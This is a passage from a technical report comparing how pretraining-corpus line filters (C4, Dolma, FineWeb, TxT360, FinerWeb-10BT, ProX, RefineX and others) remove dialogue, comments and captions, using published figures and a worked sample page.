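In July 2026, researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IIS published ELMOD, a German and English model small enough to run on a phone. Its line filter is closer to RefinedWeb's than to C4's, although *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes it as similar to C4's. The filter removes lines that are mostly digits or capitals, lines with many repeats, and lines in which certain words occur too often. The published settings contain no end-mark test, so the filter doesn't remove a line such as „Wir haben die ganze Nacht gewartet.“ for how it ends.

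It also has a different rule for one-word lines. The settings give a sequence length of three and a maximum of one word, which suggests that the filter deletes one-word lines only when at least three stand together. According to the text, the rule targets repeated short sequences. The filter would then keep a single „Nein.“ ("No.") between two longer lines, although RefinedWeb and FLUX would delete it. It could still delete a three-line quarrel of „Nein.“, „Doch.“ and „Nein.“ ("No.", "Yes, it is.", "No."), because the quarrel is a run of one-word lines, like a menu with the entries "Home", "News" and "Contact".

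The rule is a simple way to take a line's neighbours into account. Menu entries tend to come in groups, while one-word answers usually follow a question with several words. Gold and colleagues don't say whether they chose it for this reason, and they didn't test it separately.

The word lists may also cause the filter to delete dialogue. One entry is "mehr" ("more"), evidently to catch links such as "mehr lesen" ("read more"), with a count of two. It is unclear from the published settings whether the count limits how often the word may occur in a line or how long the line may be. If it limits occurrences, the filter could delete „Ich kann nicht mehr, ich will nicht mehr.“ ("I can't go on, I don't want to go on."). If it limits length, the filter could delete the short reply „Nicht mehr.“ ("Not any more.").

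Another setting, `max_loss`, is 0.1. The paper doesn't define it, but the name suggests a 10% limit on removal, twice RefinedWeb's. If so, the ferry page would do much better here. Treated as German text, it would keep "Nobody?", because the word stands alone between longer lines, and "3 comments", because the settings list no rule for counters. It would lose at most "SAME HERE", 2 of its 89 words.

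For one crawl, Gold and colleagues counted the documents left after each step. The line filter reduced 19.2 million German documents to 16.0 million, a loss of 17%. The document-level filter then cut that to 3.7 million. These are counts of documents, so they don't show how many lines were removed from the documents that remained.

Later steps probably removed more conversation than the line filter did. Gold and colleagues scored the remaining text for educational value and kept the higher-scoring text, which excluded many advertisements and logs of social media activity. They also had a language model rewrite some of the weaker pages as textbooks or blog posts. The rewritten texts were shorter, and Gold and colleagues suggest that they probably leave out colloquial content, which could include replies that had passed every line rule.

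### Does FineWeb2 adapt its punctuation test?

FineWeb2 starts from the filters of the English FineWeb corpus, which discard a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end with punctuation, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). FineWeb2 adapts this threshold, but its paper doesn't make clear whether it also adapts which characters count as punctuation.

For other languages, FineWeb2 compared several ways of choosing the limits automatically by training 207 small models on nine languages, including Arabic, Chinese, French and Thai. For the group of filters that includes the punctuation test, the best method was to set each language's limit where it would remove the lowest-scoring 10% of that language's Wikipedia. For languages without a Wikipedia, it used another reference collection.

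Basing each language's limit on its own Wikipedia is a clear improvement on applying an English percentage everywhere. Thai writers, for example, seldom end a sentence with a mark, and a limit based on Thai Wikipedia can reflect that. But Wikipedia has very little dialogue, so few lines in its French articles end in a closing guillemet. A French chapter full of speech could therefore fall below the limit if the filter doesn't count the guillemet as punctuation, though it should pass easily if the filter does.

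*FineWeb2* reports that the filters together improved scores in all nine languages, but it does not report the effect of the punctuation test separately. The corpus as it was before filtering is also public, so anyone can look up which French or Japanese pages the filters discarded and check how many were mostly dialogue.

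## Dolma, FineWeb and TxT360: measuring the terminal-punctuation rule

In 2024, three teams building English web corpora tested C4's terminal-punctuation rule separately from C4's other filters, which Google had not done. The Allen Institute for AI found that the rule improved the scores of test models and kept it for its corpus, Dolma. Hugging Face also saw scores rise, but the rule removed about 30% of the tokens, so the FineWeb team replaced it with a filter that keeps or removes whole pages. The TxT360 team counted what the rule deleted from one crawl file and decided not to use it. None of the three teams appears to have counted how many of the deleted lines were speech, comments or captions.

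### Dolma: one rule from C4's set

Dolma's web text comes from WET files processed with CCNet. CCNet's line deduplication removed about 70% of the paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation, so the punctuation rule ran on text that had already lost its most common boilerplate.

To choose the next filters, *Dolma* compared models with 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on up to 150 billion tokens. One version of the training text had no quality filter. The others used the Gopher rules (document-level tests of length, repetition and symbols), the full set of C4 rules, the punctuation rule alone, or the Gopher rules with the punctuation rule. The team tested the models on eight benchmarks, including science questions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a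 model predicts a text better.

The punctuation rule alone did better than the Gopher rules or the full set of C4 rules on both the benchmarks and perplexity. Combining it with the Gopher rules worked best. The punctuation rule flagged 22.73% of the characters for removal, and the Gopher rules flagged 15.23%.

The rule alone beat the full C4 set, which is surprising because the full set includes it. Unless the difference is noise, something else in the set must have cancelled part of the gain. The bad-words list is one candidate, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of C4's other rules.

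It is also somewhat unclear what the team tested. The main text of *Dolma* describes a rule that removes paragraphs without end punctuation, where a paragraph is any text ending in a newline (a line, in this report's terms). The datasheet describes a filter that removes a whole document if more than half its lines lack end punctuation. Both descriptions come with the same figure, 22.73%.

If 40% of a story's lines are dialogue ending in curly quotation marks and the rest are narration ending in full stops, the paragraph rule deletes all the dialogue, while the document filter keeps the whole story. If dialogue makes up 60% of the lines, the paragraph rule still keeps the narration, but the document filter deletes the whole story.

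Dolma's software can replace a flagged passage with a marker instead of deleting it. The team did this for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses on pages with at most five of them. A similar marker could show where a line was deleted.

Another Dolma filter deletes single sentences that a classifier, trained on labelled forum comments, rates as hateful or obscene. It can therefore remove an angry reply and leave the calm ones around it. In tests, a strict setting removed 29.1–34.9% of the text and generally gave better scores than a permissive one, which removed 5.5–7.3%. The Dolma team chose the permissive setting because it needed enough text to reach its target of two to three trillion tokens. Hugging Face faced a similar choice with the punctuation rule.

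### FineWeb: a gain that cost 30% of the text

FineWeb's developers tested C4's rules because C4, though smaller and older, still gave better HellaSwag scores than their own corpus. They used the April 2019 crawl, from which Google had built C4. They extracted the text with trafilatura, applied basic filters and removed near-identical documents. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens of each version of the data.

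*The FineWeb Datasets* reports these results:

| C4 rules applied | Tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| terminal punctuation | about 30% | the largest gain from any single rule |
| word lengths | 4.3% | small gain |
| curly bracket | 2.8% | small gain |
| "lorem ipsum", "javascript", policy phrases | under 0.5% each | not tested separately |
| all except terminal punctuation | about 7% | larger gain than terminal punctuation alone |
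| all of these | no figure given | matches C4 |

The paper shows the gains as curves and gives no figure for the terminal-punctuation rule. In those curves, the other rules together did better than the punctuation rule, and they removed less than a quarter as much text, so the team adopted them and left the punctuation rule out.

This differs from Dolma's result, where the punctuation rule alone beat the full set of C4 rules. The bad-words list may explain the difference, because FineWeb's description of this experiment doesn't include that list. The teams also started from different text, and if Dolma's filter applied to whole documents, they weren't testing the same rule.

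In *why do you apply "All filters except the (very destructive) terminal_punct"*, Hugging Face user bpwl0121 quoted the team's description of the rule and asked why it had left the rule out when the full set of filters scored higher. The team replied that its own punctuation filter removed less text and scored 0.428, compared with 0.425, presumably for C4's rule.

"Very destructive" refers to the amount of text removed. If other crawls lost text at the same rate as the April 2019 one, the rule would have removed about 6 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens FineWeb had after deduplication. Dialogue and comments are not among the published reasons.

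But the 30% suggests that the rule removed more than menus. Trafilatura had already removed much of the boilerplate that remained in the WET text used for C4, so boilerplate probably made up a smaller share of this 30% than of the lines the same rule deleted from C4.

### Which line rules remain

FineWeb still deletes lines that mention "javascript" or contain one of C4's policy phrases. It also discards pages that are very short, or that contain "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket.

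FineWeb may also have kept C4's minimum number of words per line, which is important for dialogue. The paper doesn't list this rule by name, but it lists a "word lengths" filter that removed 4.3% of tokens. A ban on extremely long words would hardly remove that much English text, so the filter probably includes the minimum for words per line, the minimum for sentences per page, or both. The settings in FineWeb's public processing code would show whether the words-per-line minimum was used.

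C4 deletes the line “They left us here.” when it has curly quotation marks. If FineWeb has a three-word minimum, it keeps that line but still removes “No.” and “Not yet.” In that case, dropping the punctuation rule would have saved most of the speech that C4 deleted because of typography, but not one- and two-word answers.

### From lines to pages

The team found its replacement by comparing a better and a worse version of the same crawl, from late 2013. For the better version, it had removed duplicates only within that crawl. For the worse one, it had also removed pages that appeared in later crawls, which left a higher proportion of advertisements and incoherent keyword lists.

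The team calculated more than 50 statistics for both versions, including average line length and the share of repeated text. It looked for values that were more common in the worse version, set 16 provisional limits, and trained models to test them. In the worse version, many more pages had end punctuation on fewer than 12% of their lines.

The resulting filter discards a page if

(lines ending in punctuation) / (all lines) ≤ 0.12.

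If the page passes, all its lines stay, even those without end punctuation. The team also tried a version that kept pages with no punctuated lines, and a looser limit of 8%. The next table compares them with C4's rule, using the score from the team's reply on Hugging Face.

| Rule | Tokens removed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| C4: delete each line without an end mark | about 30% | about 42.5% |
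| discard pages at or below 12% | 10.14% | 42.85% |
| same limit, but keep pages with no punctuated lines | 5.82% | 42.72% |
| limit of 8%, and keep pages with no punctuated lines | 3.42% | 42.59% |

The difference between the second and third rows shows that pages with no punctuated lines held about 4.3% of the tokens. Many were probably product lists and tables, but the group also includes comment threads typed without full stops and poems without punctuation. The team chose the stricter version, which scored 0.13 points higher than the one that kept these pages.

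FineWeb added two more page filters. One discards a page if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, and the other discards a page if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. Together, the three filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

Together, the filters therefore removed almost as much text as the rule they replaced. FineWeb shrank from 20 trillion tokens after deduplication to 15 trillion in the final corpus, a loss of a quarter. But most of the removed text was whole pages, so far fewer of the surviving pages have gaps in the middle.

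### Dialogue under the page filters

The filter for short lines is now the main risk to conversation. On the example page from the OSCAR section, Mara and Tom exchange four short remarks between two long paragraphs of narration. If trafilatura removes the menu and footer, four of the six remaining lines (66.7%) have fewer than 30 characters. This is just below the limit, so the filter keeps the page. One more short reply would make it five of seven (71%), and the filter would discard the whole page, including the narration.

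Scripts are even more exposed. If each speaker's name stands on its own line above a one-line speech, half the lines are names, and nearly all names have fewer than 30 characters. Let q be the share of speeches that are also shorter than that. The page goes if

(1 + q) / 2 ≥ 0.67, which means q ≥ 0.34.

The filter discards a script if roughly a third of its speeches are shorter than thirty characters, which is about five or six words. All eight lines of Mara and Tom's script are shorter than that, so FineWeb removes the whole scene, whereas C4 would have kept the speeches and deleted the names.

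Repeated names add to the problem. In a long script with four-letter names and speeches averaging c characters, the names make up about 4 / (4 + c) of the characters. That share reaches the 10% limit when speeches average 36 characters (about seven words) or fewer.

A comment thread can also cause the filter to remove the article above it, if the extractor keeps the comments. Suppose a news report has three paragraphs ending in full stops, followed by single-line comments without end punctuation. With 21 comments, 3 of 24 lines end in punctuation (12.5%), and the filter keeps the page. A 22nd comment lowers the share to exactly 12%, and the filter removes it. If the comments all have fewer than 30 characters, the filter for short lines removes the page at just seven comments.

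These examples follow from the published limits. Ordinary articles and most interviews with full-length answers should pass easily. The change from C4 is a clear improvement for them because each quotation stays with the narration around it.

### TxT360: counting the losses in one file

TxT360 draws its web text from 99 crawls and, like FineWeb, extracts it with trafilatura. When its developers were considering the terminal-punctuation rule, they tested it on one crawl file from early 2023, which contained 13,560 documents. The rule deleted 56,292 lines beyond those that other rules had removed, or about four per document. It removed 2,203 documents entirely, or 16.25% of the total.

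The developers judged this too aggressive, particularly for text extracted with trafilatura, and did not adopt the rule. They published examples of affected documents, which most teams have not done, but did not break the losses down by type of text. One file is a small sample of a crawl, but 13,560 documents are enough to show that the losses aren't limited to a few unusual pages.

Pages with no punctuated lines held only about 4% of FineWeb's tokens. This figure and TxT360's can both be right if such pages are mostly short, since TxT360's is a share of documents, not tokens. The two corpora had also been filtered differently beforehand.

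TxT360 kept narrower versions of RefinedWeb's line rules. It deletes a line that

- consists only of capitals, whereas RefinedWeb deletes lines that are mainly in capitals;
- consists only of digits;
- is a number followed by "likes";
- has only one word.

The third rule doesn't match "3 comments", and the first doesn't match "MARA: Never again." The last rule removes as many one-word answers as before.

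The developers also narrowed C4's "javascript" rule after noticing that it deleted text about the programming language. TxT360 deletes a line with that word only if it also contains "enable", "disable", "require", "activate" or "browser". This rule keeps "She taught herself JavaScript at night." and deletes "Please enable JavaScript to continue.", but it also deletes a programmer's comment that "this JavaScript breaks in my browser".

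Another rule deletes lines of fewer than ten words that contain a listed bad word, but only among a document's first three or last three lines, because the developers had seen short advertisements for adult sites at the top and bottom of pages. Readers' comments often come last on a page, so the rule also deletes a short comment with a swear word if it is one of the last three lines. This is much milder than C4's rule, which could discard the whole page for the same word.

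A chart of the pipeline shows that 24.77% of the original documents remained before the stage called "line corrections" and 20.34% after it. That stage lost about 18% of the documents that reached it. Deleting a few lines wouldn't normally remove so many documents, so TxT360 may use a removal gate like RefinedWeb's. The loss is similar to the 15% that FLUX's gate rejected. (The chart puts line corrections after document filtering, while the accompanying text puts line removal first.)

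### The sample page

All three pipelines keep the ferry story, which RefinedWeb discards, but they leave different amounts of it.

The page passes FineWeb's punctuation filter under any plausible list of end marks. Four of its twelve lines (1, 2, 7 and 8), or 33%, end in a single full stop. Counting the straight quotation mark on line 4 and the three full stops on line 12 raises the total to six, and counting curly quotation marks raises it to eight. Four lines have fewer than 30 characters: "Nobody even phoned.", “Nobody?”, the counter and "SAME HERE". The comment about the grandmother has exactly 30, so even a slightly higher limit would count only five of twelve lines, or 42%. No line repeats. These filters therefore keep the whole page, including the caption and all the comments.

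In Dolma, CCNet probably deletes "Nobody?", "3 comments" and "SAME HERE" first. Three of the nine remaining lines lack an end mark, if an ellipsis typed as three full stops counts as an end mark. The paragraph version of the rule deletes those three lines, and the document version keeps the page. TxT360 deletes "Nobody?" and, if its test for capitals ignores the space, "SAME HERE". Together, those two lines hold 3.4% of the words, which is below RefinedWeb's 5% limit, if TxT360 uses it.

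| Pipeline | Words left of 89 | Lines deleted |
|---|---|---|
| C4, three-word minimum | 54 | 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Dolma, if the rule deletes paragraphs | 60 | 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11 |
| Dolma, if the rule discards documents | 84 | 5, 9, 11 |
| FineWeb, with a three-word minimum | 84 | 5, 9, 11 |
| FineWeb, without one | 89 | none |
| TxT360 | 86 | 5, 11 |

Ana Ruiz's complaint about the bread and milk survives in every version except the first two.

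### Are the gaps larger than chance?

Two models trained on equally good text can score differently because they start from different random values and see different samples. FineWeb's developers reduced this variation by training two models for each version of the dataset and averaging the results. They also chose benchmarks on which scores varied little between runs. However, their list of the 16 filters has no error bars and no score for a model trained on text with none of the filters applied.

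The list gives some idea of the noise in the scores. Filters requiring an average of at least five, seven and nine words per line scored 42.39%, 42.56% and 42.27%. Discarding pages with an average line length below 56 characters gave 42.12%, while a version labelled "0.5-sampling", which removed exactly half as much text, gave 42.93%. A simple explanation is that scores can shift by several tenths of a point for reasons unrelated to the filter, though removing half of those pages may really be better than removing all of them.

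The limited number of questions is another source of error. The team cut large benchmarks to 1,000 questions. If all eight had that many, and a model answered 43% correctly, the standard error on one benchmark would be

√(0.43 × 0.57 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 points,

and on the average of eight about 0.55 points. This overstates the uncertainty when two models answer the same questions, because they tend to find the same ones hard. Still, a gap of 0.13 points, the reported cost of sparing pages without punctuation, is too small to mean much. The gap of about 0.35 points between FineWeb's page filter and C4's line rule isn't clearly larger than chance either.

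FineWeb's choice makes sense even if that gap isn't real, because a filter that scores about the same and removes a third as much text is still preferable. The finding that using the punctuation rule beats not using it is better supported, because Dolma and FineWeb both reached it, with different models and source text. But the case against exempting pages with no punctuated lines is weak, and those pages held more than 4% of the tokens.

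### What the benchmarks can show about dialogue

Seven of FineWeb's eight benchmarks test common sense, everyday situations, science or what pronouns refer to, and the eighth, MMLU, tests knowledge of school and professional subjects. All are multiple-choice, and as with the T5 tests, none requires a model to write dialogue or follow a comment thread.

HellaSwag, the benchmark that most influenced the FineWeb team's interest in C4's rules, consists of short descriptions in complete sentences. Keeping only lines that end in terminal punctuation makes the training text more like the test. This may explain part of the gain, although removing menus would also help.

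*The FineWeb Datasets* acknowledges that its evaluation covers only academic benchmarks, and that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable. It also suggests that adding other material, such as books and speech transcripts, could improve results.

Dolma's perplexity tests come closer to conversation. They include posts from Reddit, Twitter and other forums, and the International Corpus of English, which has spoken as well as written text. Results on these texts could show whether deleting speech makes a model worse at predicting speech. But the summary of the punctuation experiment reports only an overall perplexity result, and an overall improvement can hide a loss on one kind of text.

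Another Dolma experiment shows how such tests can lead designers away from dialogue. The team prepared Reddit discussions in three ways: every post and comment as its own document, comments joined into exchanges between users, and whole threads in one document. Models trained on the separate posts and comments scored best on the benchmarks. The team suspected that the joined versions did worse because of their formatting or because they introduced undesirable text such as "short and repeated comments", and it left better formats to future work.

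Dolma includes Reddit comments without the comments they answer. It also drops comments of fewer than 500 characters, so a reply must be at least roughly 90 words long to enter the corpus through this source.

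## FinerWeb-10BT: letting a model judge each line

FinerWeb-10BT is a sample of FineWeb in which a trained model has given every line a quality score. The score replaces fixed tests of punctuation, length or capitals, so a complete sentence in curly quotation marks should no longer be at risk of removal. But the labels behind the scores include "informal language" and "incomplete sentence", which describe many comments and short replies. The related systems ProX and RefineX have a model write a list of edits for each page. A gentler option is to keep a doubtful line on the page without training the language model to produce it, so that the lines around it still make sense.

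### How the lines got their labels

Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, looked for low-quality text that FineWeb's filters had missed. They define high-quality text as continuous English, written by people, from the main content of a page. Their examples of it include interviews and forum posts, so they clearly meant to keep conversation.

The work had four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, went through 20,000 documents in batches of up to 15 consecutive lines. It marked each line as Clean or named a problem, and it could invent new names.
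2. This produced 547 labels for problems. The researchers changed a label to Clean if it occurred only once, or if most of the lines they sampled for it were good.
3. OpenAI's o1-preview sorted the remaining 382 labels into eight categories of low-quality text, and the researchers corrected some of its choices by hand.
4. The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3, a small model for classifying text, on 70% of the labelled lines. They then used it to score every line in about 15 million documents.

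The labelled sample has 328,472 lines. The last two columns of the table show how the classifier sorted lines it hadn't seen in training.

| Category | Lines | Share of lines | Recognised | Mistaken for Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 283,267 | 86.24% | 91% | – |
| Formatting, style and errors | 13,150 | 4.00% | 58% | 28% |
| Bibliographical references | 8,768 | 2.67% | 78% | 14% |
| Promotion and spam | 7,339 | 2.23% | 55% | 25% |
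| Contact details | 3,898 | 1.19% | 65% | 18% |
| Navigation | 3,327 | 1.01% | 48% | 26% |
| Technical metadata | 3,298 | 1.00% | 58% | 25% |
| Legal text | 2,992 | 0.91% | 66% | 23% |
| Offensive content | 2,433 | 0.74% | 54% | 39% |

Navigation, the original reason for line rules, makes up only 1% of the lines, presumably because trafilatura and FineWeb's filters had already removed most menus. The largest low-quality category covers writing style and formatting. A filter trained on these labels therefore targets different text from C4's rules and is more likely to affect comments and speech.

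The classifier also lacks the context that GPT-4o mini had. GPT-4o mini labelled each line together with its surrounding lines, so it could treat "No." as an answer in an interview and as a button in a cookie notice. Henriksson and colleagues then separated the lines, shuffled them, and trained the classifier on each one alone. The classifier therefore has to give "No." the same score everywhere, just as a hand-written line rule does.

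### Quotations, captions and informal wording

Henriksson and colleagues name the 50 most frequent labels in a chart. None is specifically for dialogue, quotations or reader comments, but several could apply to such text, including "informal language", "excessive informality", "personal opinion", "emotional content", "incomplete sentence" and "photo credit". The chart comes after their account of the manual check, so these labels were presumably kept. They don't report how many lines each label covered, or which of the eight categories it went into.

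The next table lists labels that might fit the weaker lines of the sample page. These matches are based on the label names, since nobody has run the classifier on the page.

| Line | Text | Labels that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | “Nobody?” | "incomplete sentence", "contextual fragment" |
| 6 | Ana Ruiz outside her shop on Monday | "incomplete sentence" |
| 10 | my nan is stuck over there lol | "informal language" |
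| 11 | SAME HERE | "contextual fragment" |
| 12 | no idea when its coming back... | "spelling errors", "minor grammatical errors" |

Lines 2 to 4 are complete sentences in standard English, so none of the label names gives a reason to remove them. This improves on C4, which deletes line 3 because of its curly quotation mark. The fragments and comments are now the lines at risk of removal.

The published examples are somewhat reassuring, because some informal lines score highly. One of the highest-scoring lines is "I'd love it if you'd visit and give me your impressions and/or suggestions," and another starts with a lower-case letter. The lowest-scoring lines are plainly boilerplate, such as a patent number, a list of photo tags and a bank's copyright notice. But examples from the two extremes don't show what happens in the middle, where a comment with a spelling mistake probably falls.

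Offensive language is a clearer case, since GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled "shut up" as toxic. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this to an overly sensitive filter for offensive language, and they adjusted some labels by hand to correct for this kind of bias. "Shut up." is an ordinary line in a quarrel, and removing it changes the conversation just as removing "No." does.

The bias has partly moved from the rule to the labelling model. C4 favours text that ends in certain characters, while these labels seem to favour complete, correct and fairly formal text. The new preference is closer to what people mean by quality, but it is harder to inspect than C4's code because each line's score comes from a model trained on another model's labels.

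The human check was too small to settle the matter. Two annotators checked the label on each of the 726 lines in 50 documents. Their chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4o mini on whether a line was Clean was 0.78 and 0.67, where 1 is perfect. They saw the model's label before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. If 14% of these lines were low-quality, as in the full sample, the check covered only about 100 such lines, spread over eight categories. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter also warn, in *Model Card for FinerWeb Line Quality Classifier*, that the classifier may work poorly on specialised text and in languages other than English.

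### How much the thresholds removed

The classifier scores each line from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be Clean. Henriksson and colleagues made one version of the corpus without lines scoring below 0.50, which removed 8% of the text, and another without lines scoring below 0.90, which removed 25%.

The stricter threshold must have removed a lot of text that GPT-4o mini would have accepted. The model labelled only about 14% of the sampled lines as low-quality, but 25% of lines score below 0.90. If the sample is typical of the corpus, GPT-4o mini would probably have marked nearly half of the deleted lines Clean (11 of the 25 percentage points), even if the threshold caught every low-quality line. The best lines shown in the paper score about 0.967, so a line needs to score near the top of the scale to survive.

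To test the effect, the team trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on the original sample and on both filtered versions. They trained five models on each version for the same number of steps and measured accuracy on HellaSwag during training.

Both filtered versions did better on HellaSwag than the original. They reached the original's best score about 6,000 steps earlier, saving 32% of the training time, and both ended at about 0.31. The paper reports a final gap of "0.1 points", which can't be on this scale because all the scores in its chart lie between 0.24 and 0.31. The gap is therefore small, though the five runs make it unlikely to be chance. Guessing among the test's four endings would score 0.25, so these models had learned only a little of what it measures.

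All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on the smaller, filtered versions saw some text more than once. With 25% of the data removed, a model made about 1.33 passes through the data instead of one. This repetition probably doesn't explain the gain, because the models trained on filtered data were already slightly ahead at the end of their first pass.

The experiment lacks a comparison with random removal, which Henriksson and colleagues name as future work. If a model trained on text with a random 25% removed did equally well, the classifier's choices wouldn't explain the gain. That result seems unlikely, since random deletion has no obvious way to help. A comparison with a simple rule that deletes the same amount would be more informative, because it would show whether using a model to choose lines is worth the extra compute. Another useful test would delete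 only the navigation, legal and metadata lines and keep those labelled for style. If that version scored as well, there would be no reason to remove informal writing.

The release makes such tests easier because it stores each document's line scores separately from its text. A researcher could pick out lines of speech and count how many fall below each threshold, and a user who wants comments can ignore the scores.

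### Models that write the edits

ProX and RefineX also use a small model to clean each page, but the model works on a stretch of text and writes a short program of edits, which Python then executes. Because the model sees neighbouring lines, it could in principle keep "No." after a question and delete it in a menu.

In *Programming Every Example*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced ProX. They had Llama 3 models write editing programs for a set of sample pages, then trained models of 0.3 to 1.7 billion parameters to write similar programs. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RefineX*, thought large models made too many mistakes when writing such programs directly, so they had a 72-billion-parameter model write a cleaned version of each page. A program then compared this version with the original to find the smallest set of changes. They kept the deletions, discarded the insertions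 and replacements, and trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the result.

| | ProX | RefineX |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pages | can delete a page | no such operation |
| Lines | can delete a run of lines | can delete a run of lines |
| Inside a line | can replace one string with another | can delete a string that occurs once in the line |
| Text in view | about 1,500 tokens | up to 12,000 tokens |
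| Can add words | yes | no |

RefineX allows only deletions because large models tend to rewrite text. When Bi and colleagues told a large model only to delete text, it still added 5 to 19 new words per 1,000 tokens. Such a model might correct "its coming back" and remove "lol", and the corpus would contain a comment that nobody wrote. RefineX deliberately leaves spelling mistakes in place.

Neither system has a limit as simple as RefinedWeb's 5% gate. Zhou and colleagues limited the share of text that could be removed in their training examples, which limits the trained model only indirectly. Bi and colleagues discarded training examples with long insertions or replacements, or with very short deletions. Their program also skips a deletion inside a line if the string to be deleted occurs more than once in that line. These rules would not prevent either model from deleting every reply in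 an interview if it had learned to classify replies as noise.

Zhou and colleagues count "content lacking educational value" as noise to remove, along with advertisements and meaningless links. That could include an ordinary conversation, such as a chat about a late ferry. Their smallest model kept 23.2% of the tokens and their largest 28.8%, though most of this loss probably comes from discarding whole pages.

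ProX and RefineX both improved test scores. In the ProX experiments, a model trained on raw text averaged 42.1 over ten tests. Discarding poor pages raised this to 43.5, and editing the rest raised it to 44.6. Bi and colleagues ran a similar experiment starting from pages that ProX had selected, and got 42.0 with no further editing, 43.5 with ProX's edits and 44.7 with RefineX's. Editing inside pages seems to help. As with the earlier corpora, none of the tests involves continuing a conversation.

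Bi and colleagues also had another model rate texts from 1 to 5 before and after cleaning:

| Rating before | System | Rating rose | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ProX | 21.5% | 5.47% |
| 3 | RefineX | 41.2% | 4.58% |
| 4 | ProX | 8.3% | 5.64% |
| 4 | RefineX | 12.7% | 4.86% |

Even with RefineX, about one good text in twenty got worse. This risk matters more for texts that were already good, because fewer of them improve. If Bi and colleagues published the texts whose ratings fell, others could check whether interviews and stories were overrepresented among them.

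*UltraX* (2026), a newer system of this kind, explicitly instructs its model to keep informal wording, including poor grammar that a reader can still understand. Its instructions also call for removing requests to subscribe and empty image placeholders such as "[Image]", but they don't mention captions that describe a picture. Under these instructions, all three comments on the sample page should stay. Written instructions are easier to inspect than a learned preference, provided the model follows them.

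### Can models follow a cleaning recipe?

*CDR-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can carry out a series of cleaning steps exactly. It has 3,462 tasks built from 29 operations, such as removing links or rejecting texts below a certain length. Ordinary code computes the correct answer for each task, so no model has to judge the results.

The order of the steps matters for many of the tasks and for the ferry story. With curly quotation marks throughout, the story fails a five-sentence minimum applied after C4's line rules, but would pass if the minimum were applied before them.

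The benchmark groups tasks that have the same operations in different orders, and a model passes a group only if it gets every order right. Every model passed fewer than 5% of groups when the order of the edits varied, and fewer than 19% when the position of a filter varied. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62% of tasks with the filter at the start but only 15% with the filter at the end. These figures are for simple prompts, and a model needed to succeed with only one of three wordings.

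The scoring also counts small formatting differences as failures. The main tests ran with the models' reasoning modes off, because cleaning a whole corpus has to use little compute per page. Turning reasoning on raised one model's score on the filter tasks by nearly 20 percentage points. Newer models may do better still, but a corpus builder would have to run the reasoning on billions of pages.

The result counts more strongly against having a model return the cleaned page than against ProX or RefineX, where ordinary code makes the changes. It also concerns only whether a model follows instructions. A model could pass every task and still be bad at identifying which lines belong to a conversation.

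### Keeping a line without training on it

All the methods so far either keep a line or remove it. Loss masking is a third option. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong its next-token predictions were. With masking, a flagged line stays in the text, but the predictions of its tokens don't count toward the loss.

Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens of a page, and let mₜ be 0 if token xₜ is in a flagged line and 1 otherwise. The loss is

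L = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ.

Flagging a token removes it from the sum but leaves it in the context x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ of every later token, while deleting it removes it from both.

Lines 2 to 5 of the sample page show the difference. Suppose C4's end-mark test flags lines 3 and 5, which end in curly quotation marks.

| Line | Text | Trained on? | Context after deletion | Context with masking |
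|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | “We heard nothing from the company,” said Ana Ruiz, who runs the shop. | yes | line 1 | line 1 |
| 3 | “They left us here with no bread and no milk.” | no | line is gone | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | "Nobody even phoned." | yes | lines 1 and 2 | lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | “Nobody?” | no | line is gone | lines 1 to 4 |

The model trains on the same 16 of the 27 words whether the other 11 are masked or deleted. But masking keeps Ana Ruiz's complaint about the bread and milk in the context, while deletion makes the model learn to predict "Nobody even phoned." without it.

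Masking helps more when deleting a line would change the meaning. In the exchange about the boat, RefinedWeb's rule deletes the answer, "No." Masking would keep that answer in the model's context when it predicts "Then who told you it had gone?" In the play, masking the names Mara and Tom would keep them in the context, where they identify the speakers.

Masking only partly makes up for the loss, because the model learns to continue after "No." but gets no practice in answering "No." itself. If a rule flags most short replies, a model trained this way could become better at following conversations than at taking part in them.

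Rho-1, a 2024 method by Lin and colleagues, already counts only selected tokens in the loss. In a comparison on mathematical text by Zhou and colleagues, it used 9 billion of 15 billion tokens for the loss. The resulting model scored higher than one trained on all 15 billion in each of the six tests with results for both, for example 53.8 against 47.6 on a set of word problems. Leaving many tokens out of the loss can therefore improve a model, but this result doesn't show that masking whole lines would help with dialogue, since Rho-1 selects single tokens and the test was on mathematics.

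Masking also takes more computation than deletion because the model still has to process the flagged lines, which take up space in its context window. On a page that is half menu, masking would waste about half the computation. The corpus also has to record which lines are flagged, so a plain text file would need markers.

A builder could therefore delete the obvious boilerplate and mask only the doubtful lines. Using FinerWeb-10BT's existing scores, with no new labelling, they could delete lines below 0.50 and mask those between 0.50 and 0.90, about 17% of the total, keeping them as context. Henriksson and colleagues didn't test this, but it would need only one more set of training runs like theirs, ideally with a test of dialogue alongside HellaSwag.

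## Training runs with looser filters and with different kinds of text

Line rules delete some speech, comments and captions, but no published experiment seems to have tested directly whether this makes the trained model worse. In the closest experiments, large models with enough training did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on filtered text, and NVIDIA exempted its best pages from hand-written filters and got more good text with no loss of accuracy. Models trained only on discussions or interviews scored below a model trained on a mixture, but above one trained only on news.

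### Unfiltered text against five filters

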